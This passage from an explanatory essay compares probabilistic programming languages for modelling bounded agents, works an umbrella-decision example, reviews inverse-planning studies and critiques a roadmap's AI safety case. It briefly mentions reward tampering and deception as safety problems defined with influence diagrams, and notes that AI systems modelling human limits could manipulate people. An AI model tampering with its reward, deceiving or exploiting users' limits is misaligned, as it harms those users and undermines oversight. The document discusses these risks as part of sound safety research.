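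Batz and colleagues point out that a weighted program isn't strictly executable, because nothing in it makes the choices. It specifies a problem that a person or another program has to solve. Van Koevering and colleagues write ski rental as a single algebraic expression and give a complete set of equations for proving that two such expressions match step by step. Ahrens and colleagues built a prototype in Caesar, an existing tool for verifying probabilistic programs. The user still has to think of an invariant for each loop, which is the hard part, and an automated solver checks it. They tested the prototype on waiting costs in a queue, the origins of database answers, security clearances in a network and a counter shared by several processes.

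### Effect handlers

Changing the semiring changes the meaning of two operations, whereas an effect handler, a separate piece of code, can change the meaning of any operation a program declares. The research organisation Basis develops effectful, a Python library based on this idea. Basis' *Introducing Effectful* starts with an operation called "add" that has no meaning at first, so a test that 1 + 3 equals 2 + 2 fails. The test passes inside a block of code where a handler defines "add" as ordinary addition.

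A second handler leaves sums unevaluated, as pieces of text that other code can inspect. Under this handler, *x* + 2 equals *x* + 2 even though *x* has no value, but the first test fails again, because "1 + 3" and "2 + 2" are different texts. The tutorial then combines the two handlers. One adds when both inputs are numbers and forwards every other case to the next, which keeps the sum as text. Further handlers reorder and regroup the terms, so the program treats (*x* + 2) + (2 + *y*) and *x* + ((3 + *y*) + 1) as equal.

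A program for the umbrella problem could call "choose" and "draw" without defining either. If the handlers for both calls picked at random, the program would simulate one morning. It would solve the decision problem if the handler for "choose" tried both actions and kept the better one, and the handler for "draw" tried both kinds of weather and averaged the results. These last two handlers have to run the rest of the program once for each option, so the order of the calls again determines whether the answer is −3.5 or 1.

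Basis (2025) lists examples for the library, including angelic nondeterminism, in which choices resolve in the program's favour, and agents built on language models. Another example, Basis' *Semi-ring Dictionaries*, concerns speed. The program adds 1 to every value in a dictionary, which is a table of keys and values, then makes a second pass over the result to add 1 again. An optional handler merges the two passes into one, which gives the same answer with less work.

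Handlers are the most direct way to make solvers exchangeable. A handler could also measure computation by adding 1 to a counter at every call and then forwarding the call unchanged. But this freedom makes programs harder to reason about. A handler in effectful is an ordinary Python function, so a user could install a pair of operations that breaks the distributive law, and a shortcut that relied on the law would then give wrong answers. The tutorial's first test shows the general difficulty, since the same line of code is true under one handler and false under another.

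### Tensor equations

In *Tensor Logic*, Domingos (2025) takes the opposite approach and tries to reduce all AI programming to one construct, the tensor equation. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, such as a list, a table or a stack of tables. A tensor equation multiplies tensors and sums over every index that doesn't appear on its left-hand side. Domingos observes that a logical rule has the same form. An example is the rule that one can get from A to B if some town has a road from A and a road to B. If 1 stands for a road that exists and 0 for one that doesn't, multiplying the two values for each town and summing over the towns gives the number of towns that qualify. A step function then turns any positive number into 1, which means "true".

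Probabilities need no step function. Domingos also writes a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, in about a dozen equations.

For optimisation, Domingos allows an equation to take a maximum instead of a sum, as an optional convenience. With *P* for the probabilities of the weather *w* and *U* for the payoff of each action *a*, two equations solve the umbrella problem:

> EU[a] = P[w] U[a, w]
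>
> Best max= EU[a]

The first equation sums over the weather, and the second takes the maximum over actions, which gives −3.5. The notation also allows the opposite order, because the indices show which variable each equation removes but not who knows its value.

Tensor logic also has a temperature, which works like the inverse of β. Objects can have learned lists of numbers that represent how similar they are. At a temperature of 0 the program only makes deductions, and at higher temperatures it also applies conclusions about one object to similar objects. Domingos argues that such reasoning is immune to hallucination when the temperature is low enough. At best, this means that every conclusion follows from the program's rules and facts, so a conclusion can still be wrong if one of those facts is wrong.

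Domingos's definition of the language does not represent how much computation a program uses. The same equations could run forwards from the known facts or backwards from a question. Domingos proposes two ways to run them at scale. One sends mostly empty tensors to a database engine and full ones to graphics chips. The other compresses all the tensors so that everything runs on graphics chips, with a small chance of error. In 2025, an implementation written directly for graphics chips was still one of the next steps.

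### Languages that let the user choose the solver

Much recent work on probabilistic languages concerns the fourth requirement. MultiPPL, on the programme of the SPLASH (2025) conference, joins two languages in one program. One calculates exact probabilities and the other estimates them from weighted samples, so a programmer can use each where it works best. MultiPPL comes with a proof that the combination gives sound results. GenJAX, which Becker, Huot and colleagues presented in January 2026, lets users program their own inference algorithms and run many copies in parallel.

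LAFI, a workshop on languages for inference, had the same emphasis that month. Two of the four research talks in its opening session were about causal models, and the other two were about faster sampling on graphics chips. In an industry talk, *A Programming Languages Take on Principled Foundations for AI*, Gopinathan (2026) described Basis's plan to build on program synthesis, probabilistic programming and algebraic effects, the theory behind effect handlers.

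### How the languages compare

| Language | Nesting | Scope | Cost-aware meaning | Exchangeable solvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church, WebPPL | yes, queries inside queries | up to the programmer | no, a program denotes a distribution over answers | yes in WebPPL, which offers several inference methods |
| Weighted programs | one ⊕ in the 2022 language; averages, maxima and minima in the 2026 one | set by the order of statements | yes, where the modeller adds weights | partly, through a tool that checks invariants |
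| effectful | yes, with suitable handlers | set by the block in which a handler is active | possible with a counting handler | yes |
| Tensor logic | yes, through separate equations | indices show what is summed, but not who knows it | no | partly, with several methods proposed |
| memo | yes, to any depth | yes, and the compiler enforces it | modellers write costs into an agent's utility | no, only enumeration |

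No language in the table meets all four requirements. Nesting is the easiest to find, and cost-aware meaning is the hardest. Benthall and Lujan's decision processes are built for problems in which an agent chooses how much of a costly mental resource to use, but they are a modelling framework rather than a programming language.

The strengths in the table can also conflict. memo's compiler can detect when Zoe's choice depends on something she doesn't know, because the meaning of "chooses" is fixed and the compiler can identify which agent makes each choice. In effectful, any handler can redefine "choose", so a compiler can't determine from the program alone whether a choice will have this problem. Combining memo's check with effectful's flexibility would require rules about what a handler may do, which a compiler could check before the program runs. Type systems are the usual way to state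 such rules. In one of the LAFI talks, Eli Bingham, who co-wrote the roadmap's chapter, and others proposed typed abstractions for causal probabilistic programs. A comparable system for choices and computation would have to track what an agent knows and what it has already computed.

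## One program for a bounded agent, and the case for such programs in AI safety

No existing language meets all four requirements, but a short program in pseudocode can use all four modes of reasoning. Suppose a walker has weather readings and can calculate exactly what they imply. Doing the calculation lowers some walkers' satisfaction by 2 units and others' by 6, and an observer considers the two equally likely. The walker decides whether to do the calculation and then whether to take an umbrella. The observer sees that the walker skipped the calculation and wants to know how much satisfaction the walker would have lost by doing it. There is also a 0.3 probability that a neighbour has borrowed the umbrella. The walker knows whether this has happened, but the observer doesn't.

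```
walker(cost, borrowed):
    options = actions allowed by "if borrowed, not take"   # logic
    blind   = max over options of                          # optimisation
                  average over weather of payoff           # probability
    sighted = average over weather of                      # probability
                  max over options of payoff               # optimisation
    choose softly, with β = 0.5, between                   # limited computation
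        skip:       blind
        calculate:  sighted − cost

observer():
    cost     = 2 or 6, equally likely                      # probability
    borrowed = true with probability 0.3                   # probability
    keep only runs where walker(cost, borrowed) skips      # probability
    return the probabilities of "cost = 6" and "borrowed"
```

Here "blind" is the value of choosing without knowing the weather, and "sighted" is the value of choosing after learning it.

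### From a skipped calculation to its cost

Suppose first that the umbrella is always at home.

1. Logic: the constraint rules nothing out, so the walker can take the umbrella or leave it.
2. Probability and optimisation: "blind" is −3.5 and "sighted" is 1, so the calculation is worth 4.5 before costs.
3. Limited computation: subtracting the cost leaves a net gain of 2.5 if the cost is 2, and a net loss of 1.5 if it is 6. With the softened choice, the walker skips the calculation with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.5 × 2.5)) = 0.223 in the first case and 1/(1 + exp(−0.5 × 1.5)) = 0.679 in the second.
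4. Probability: the two costs were equally likely beforehand, so the probability that the cost is 6 is now 0.679/(0.679 + 0.223) = 0.753.

If the umbrella is at the neighbour's, the constraint leaves the walker only one action. The walker averages −10 with or without the calculation, so calculating only lowers the net score by the penalty for computation. There are four cases.

| Cost | Umbrella | Prior probability | Net gain from calculating | Probability of skipping | Prior × skipping |
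|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | at home | 0.35 | 2.5 | 0.223 | 0.0779 |
| 6 | at home | 0.35 | −1.5 | 0.679 | 0.2377 |
| 2 | borrowed | 0.15 | −2 | 0.731 | 0.1097 |
| 6 | borrowed | 0.15 | −6 | 0.953 | 0.1429 |

The last column adds up to 0.5682. The two rows with a cost of 6 make up 0.670 of that total, so the probability of a high cost falls from 0.753 to 0.670. The probability that the neighbour has the umbrella rises from 0.3 to 0.444. A missing umbrella would also explain skipping the calculation, so there is less need to explain it by a high cost.

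More evidence can separate the two explanations. If the walker comes out carrying the umbrella, logic rules out the last two rows and the probability of a high cost returns to 0.753. If the walker comes out without it, the neighbour must have it, because in this program a walker who has an umbrella and hasn't calculated always takes it. The probability of a high cost then drops to 0.566.

The explanation affects which kind of help an assistant should offer. Suppose an assistant can give this walker either a free forecast or a spare umbrella. The forecast adds 4.5 if the walker's own umbrella is at home and nothing otherwise, an average of 2.5. The spare umbrella adds 6.5 if the neighbour has the walker's own and nothing otherwise, an average of 2.9. The spare umbrella is the better offer, but an assistant whose program left out the neighbour would offer the forecast.

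As before, the modeller has to supply the cost, and the program doesn't count its own computation. It also assumes that the walker already knows what the calculation is worth, perhaps from experience of similar mornings.

### Inferring what a limited planner wants

Inverse planning uses a model of how someone makes decisions to infer the causes of their behaviour. The simplest versions assume that people nearly always choose the best action and make occasional mistakes at random. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, pointed out that people's mistakes are often systematic. If someone smokes every day while wishing to quit, a model that assumes random mistakes will infer that they want to smoke.

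They wrote agents in WebPPL that can hold false beliefs and give too much weight to the present. If a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value, an agent takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But it prefers $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 now) to $100 in 30 days ($3.23), and changes its mind when the thirtieth day arrives. A single argument in the program determines whether the agent foresees this change.

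In one example, an agent ate at a doughnut shop on two outings and at a vegetarian café on a third. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, because the doughnuts could have tempted it on the way. A model that didn't allow for temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and had to treat one outing as noise. When 120 people judged similar episodes, they also rated temptation as the most plausible explanation.

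*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models mistakes that come from incomplete planning. Its agents search until a randomly drawn budget runs out, follow the partial plan they have, and then plan again. In one maze, an agent heading for a blue gem uses up its key on the first door before collecting the other keys it needs. The observer program, written in Gen, still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem.

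Eight people judged the agent's goal at several points in ten such episodes. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the program's, against 0.51 for a standard method that assumes random slips. This was a small pilot study, but the comparison favoured the standard method, which received the agents' routes in advance. Without that help, the standard method failed to converge in the maze and took more than two minutes of computing per step on average. The new program took less than a second, because it extends an imagined plan only when the agent has acted beyond the end of it. When five people did the planning themselves, the program's choice of goal three-quarters of the way through each episode was right 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time in a word-building task.

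An observer can also infer the search budget itself. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, object that in the random-slip model an action's probability depends only on its true value, not on how hard that value is to find. They use search methods that can stop after any step with a usable answer. A 20-step run also shows what an agent with a budget of 1, 5 or 10 steps would do, so comparing budgets takes little extra computation.

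In simulated mazes, the method predicted 44% of an agent's moves, compared with 20% for the random-slip model. This was an easy test, because the simulated agents used the same search procedure that the method assumed. The gain was much smaller for human chess moves, where the method predicted 44.17% and a rival that varied a different search setting predicted 43.77%. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, although using these budgets improved the predictions only slightly.

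Berke, Tenenbaum and colleagues, in *Thinking about Thinking as Rational Computation*, studied a problem very close to the observer's. Participants watched a character called Alex pause over a sliding-car puzzle and then solve it, and judged how much of the pause Alex had spent daydreaming. Their answers had a correlation of 0.92 with a model that estimated how much thinking each puzzle needed, and 0.67 with a model that counted only the moves in the solution. In a second experiment, participants judged how much of the solution Alex had remembered, and the correlations were 0.90 and 0.23.

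People evidently take unseen computation into account. The evidence that they expect it to be efficient is weaker, because a model of unguided search reached 0.84 in the first experiment and 0.76 in the second. *People Reconstruct Others’ Cognitive Processes by Representing Their Minds as Computational Systems* found in six further experiments that people estimate how hard a problem is by thinking it through themselves, yet still make unbiased inferences about others.

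Newer programs relax the assumptions of the early ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had to list every possible goal beforehand, whereas *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) generates new ones from the scene. If someone stacks the letter "i" on the letter "n", the program may propose that the word will be "pink". In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), the observer needs to find out which of several wizards holds an amulet, and can do so by watching another agent. The observer, who is also a bounded agent, uses the inference method of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues and compares the expected cost of watching with that of acting now.

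### The roadmap's safety case

Mineault and colleagues begin with specification, arguing that engineers cannot reliably build or verify a safe system unless someone can define "safe" in formal, executable terms. A program like the walker's is executable in this sense. One can change the cost and run the program to see the effect, or state a requirement such as "never advise an action that the constraint forbids" and check whether the program meets it in every case.

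Models of bounded agents matter for AI safety because an AI system that serves people has to work out what they want from imperfect behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such a system should not take a person's failure to reach a goal as evidence that the person never wanted it. Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* that AI assistants should have an explicit model of a user's goals, false beliefs and limited resources, because an ability to model users that merely emerges from training on human text may be brittle.

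A seller could use the same inference to detect that a customer finds it hard to compare prices, and exploit this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that governments and security agencies will probably adopt mature versions of such inference for surveillance. A good model of human limits makes an AI system better at both helping and manipulating people, so the system's safety depends on what else constrains it.

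The second part of the roadmap's case is about assurance. The roadmap proposes dividing a model of the mind into modules, such as perception, memory and decision-making, with clear interfaces so that engineers can inspect and verify each one separately. In the walker program, an engineer could check the line that applies the constraint without knowing anything about payoffs. But checking the parts is not enough, because "blind" and "sighted" use the same average and the same maximum. Even if both operations are correct, using "blind" where "sighted" belongs, or the reverse, would still give a wrong answer.

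Writing such programs by hand is slow, so the roadmap proposes three foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for use in many tasks:

- A behavioural model predicts what people or animals do across many experiments. It might predict how often walkers skip the calculation.
- A cognitive model takes a description of a task, along with data on behaviour, and writes a probabilistic program that explains the behaviour. Its output would resemble the pseudocode above.
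- An inference model takes a program, some data and a limit on resources, and returns approximate answers. It might return about 0.67 directly, without working through the four cases. Its training data could include response times and eye movements, as measures of how much effort people spend.

The first part of this plan is in some tension with the rest. The roadmap concedes that researchers have found it frustratingly difficult to write down human inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that help people learn from few examples, so it proposes to specify them implicitly through tasks and records of how people perform them. But a dataset doesn't give people a definition of "safe" that they can read or check. The cognitive model is supposed to turn the data into readable programs, so much of the safety case depends on it.

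Mineault and colleagues' training plan appears to link the technical risks that they describe as mostly independent. The cognitive model could learn partly from behaviour that the behavioural model generates, and the inference model partly from programs that the cognitive model writes. A bias in the behavioural model could therefore reach the other two.

### Language models that write the programs

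Language models can already do part of the cognitive model's job. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), a language model translates a description of a scene into a formal planning problem, and a conventional program then infers the agent's goal. The model of the agent is fixed in advance, and the only mistakes it allows for are random slips. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) instead constructs a model of the agent to suit the situation.

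*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) applies the idea to robots that learn from a few demonstrations. A vision-language model proposes Python programs that might express what the demonstrator intended, including subgoals, the order of steps and physical constraints. A planner with limited rationality then scores each program by how well it explains the demonstration. The limits apply to both the choice of steps and the path of each movement. The system uses all four modes, though it does so by joining a general-purpose language to a separate planner.

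Under the roadmap, programs should also be able to call a language model as a primitive distribution, so that the model supplies a probability wherever the programmer has no formula. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model this way for changes of belief. For example, when someone looking for a cup opens an empty cupboard, the language model estimates how likely each new belief about the cup's location is, given the old belief and what the person saw. The rest of the program combines these estimates with a model of planning to compare possible goals.

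This is progress since 2024, but on a narrower task than the roadmap describes. These systems infer goals or intentions in particular settings, whereas the proposed cognitive model would learn from large collections of behavioural data to explain how people handle almost any task.

Checking also matters more when programs are written automatically. Suppose a language model writes the version of the walker program without the neighbour and mistakenly uses "sighted" for both options. The program runs normally, but calculating now seems to bring no benefit, and the observer's probability of a high cost is 0.566 instead of 0.753. A compiler like memo's, which rejects a choice that depends on something the agent doesn't know, could catch this error before anyone relied on the answer.

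### Joining models and paying for memory

The roadmap suggests building a language for tasks out of influence diagrams, which are networks of chance events, decisions and payoffs. Researchers have used these diagrams to define several safety problems, including deception and reward tampering, in which an AI system alters its own reward signal. Benthall and Lujan's structural causal decision processes extend the diagrams in two ways that matter for bounded agents.

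The first is a rule for joining models. Two models can share variables, called the bridge, through which the first affects the second. Suppose each model has 100 decision rules and the bridge has five possible values. Searching every pair of rules takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 checks, but solving the second model once for each value of the bridge, and then solving the first, takes only 5 × 100 + 100 = 600.

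This shortcut is valid if the bridge affects the second model's payoffs only through that model's decisions and the information behind them. When a past choice matters in more than one way, the bridge must include more information. For example, if spending a lot this year makes ordinary spending less satisfying next year, the bridge must include this year's spending as well as the savings left over. The walker program has the same structure. The first stage is the choice to calculate, the bridge is what the walker knows about the weather, and "blind" and "sighted" are the values of the second stage.

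The second extension makes memory part of the decision. In Benthall and Lujan's example, a consumer sees a total income each period but not how much of it is permanent. The consumer keeps a running estimate, and random noise disturbs the estimate between periods. Keeping the noise to a standard deviation of *r* reduces the consumer's utility by 1/*r*, so halving *r* from 1 to 0.5 increases the reduction from 1 to 2. The consumer therefore chooses how accurately to remember, as well as how much to spend. The standard framework for decisions under partial information can't represent the choice about memory.

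Benthall and Lujan are building a software library, scikit-agent, around these models. Efficient algorithms for solving them and fitting them to data are still future work, as is the version with several agents. That version would be needed to model an observer who also acts, for example by offering the walker a spare umbrella.

### Solved benchmarks, capable agents and opaque parts

In 2024 the roadmap cited ARC, a set of visual puzzles, as evidence that people still reasoned in ways that AI systems did not. It recommended collecting more tasks on which people greatly outperform AI. That evidence is now out of date, because AI models have largely solved even ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor on which OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 (Chollet and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*). A gap in scores is therefore a poor guide to which human abilities will be worth copying in a few years.

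The argument about specification still holds, because it doesn't depend on people being better at puzzles. Even a system that solves every puzzle needs someone to specify what it should and shouldn't do. The roadmap also criticised AI systems for failing at ARC even with biologically implausible amounts of computing. A resource-rational comparison would look at how much computation and how many examples a solution takes, which a score alone doesn't measure. But if AI systems overtake people on those measures too, the case for copying human inductive biases will have to rest on those biases being predictable or safe, and the roadmap gives much less evidence for that.

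A second objection is that developers built today's most capable agents without any of these languages. If general training produces good reasoning about limited resources, a special language for it may be unnecessary. *BAGEN* (2026) tested this kind of reasoning by asking five frontier models, at successive points in a task, to estimate a range for the resources they would still need. The accuracy of a model's estimates was largely unrelated to its performance on the task. The estimates tended to be too optimistic, and the models recognised failure late. A walker with the same bias, who expects the calculation to use 2 units when it will use 6, will usually do it and end up 1.5 units worse off than by skipping it.

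So greater capability has not given agents accurate knowledge of their own limits, and a formal account of the value of computation provides a standard for measuring how far they fall short. This supports the theory more than it supports probabilistic programming languages. *BAGEN* also found that a simple rule for stopping early made the estimates useful, and that ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning improved them in a block-pushing puzzle. Neither remedy needed a probabilistic program, so the case for using these languages to describe and test agents is stronger than the case for using them to build agents.

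The most serious objection is that the program's text doesn't explain how its neural components work. A line that reads "ask the language model how likely this walker is to skip" is clear, but it doesn't show how the model arrives at its answer. Suppose the umbrella is at home and the model puts the probability of skipping at a cost of 2 at 0.5, when the correct value is 0.223. The observer's probability of a high cost then falls from 0.753 to 0.576, and the error can't be seen in the program's text.

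Clear interfaces limit this problem in two ways. A tester can compare the component's probabilities with how often walkers actually skip, without understanding its inner workings. The rest of the program can also restrict what the component can affect. If the constraint about the borrowed umbrella is in ordinary code, no output from the language model can lead the program to recommend taking an umbrella that isn't there. These guarantees are worthwhile, but they cover the structure around the component, and the component itself has been checked only in the situations somebody tested.

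The difficulty is greater when the whole agent is a neural network and the program is only a theory of its behaviour. A theory can predict well and still describe the wrong process, since a walker may skip a calculation either because its penalty is high or because the umbrella is missing. Experimenters can distinguish these explanations by intervening. Suppose the calculation's penalty is lowered from 6 to 4. A walker whose umbrella is at home then skips the calculation 44% of the time instead of 68%, but a walker whose neighbour has the umbrella still skips it 88% of the time. Experimenters can likewise change a neural agent's penalties and see which program predicts the change, although they can only test programs they have thought of.
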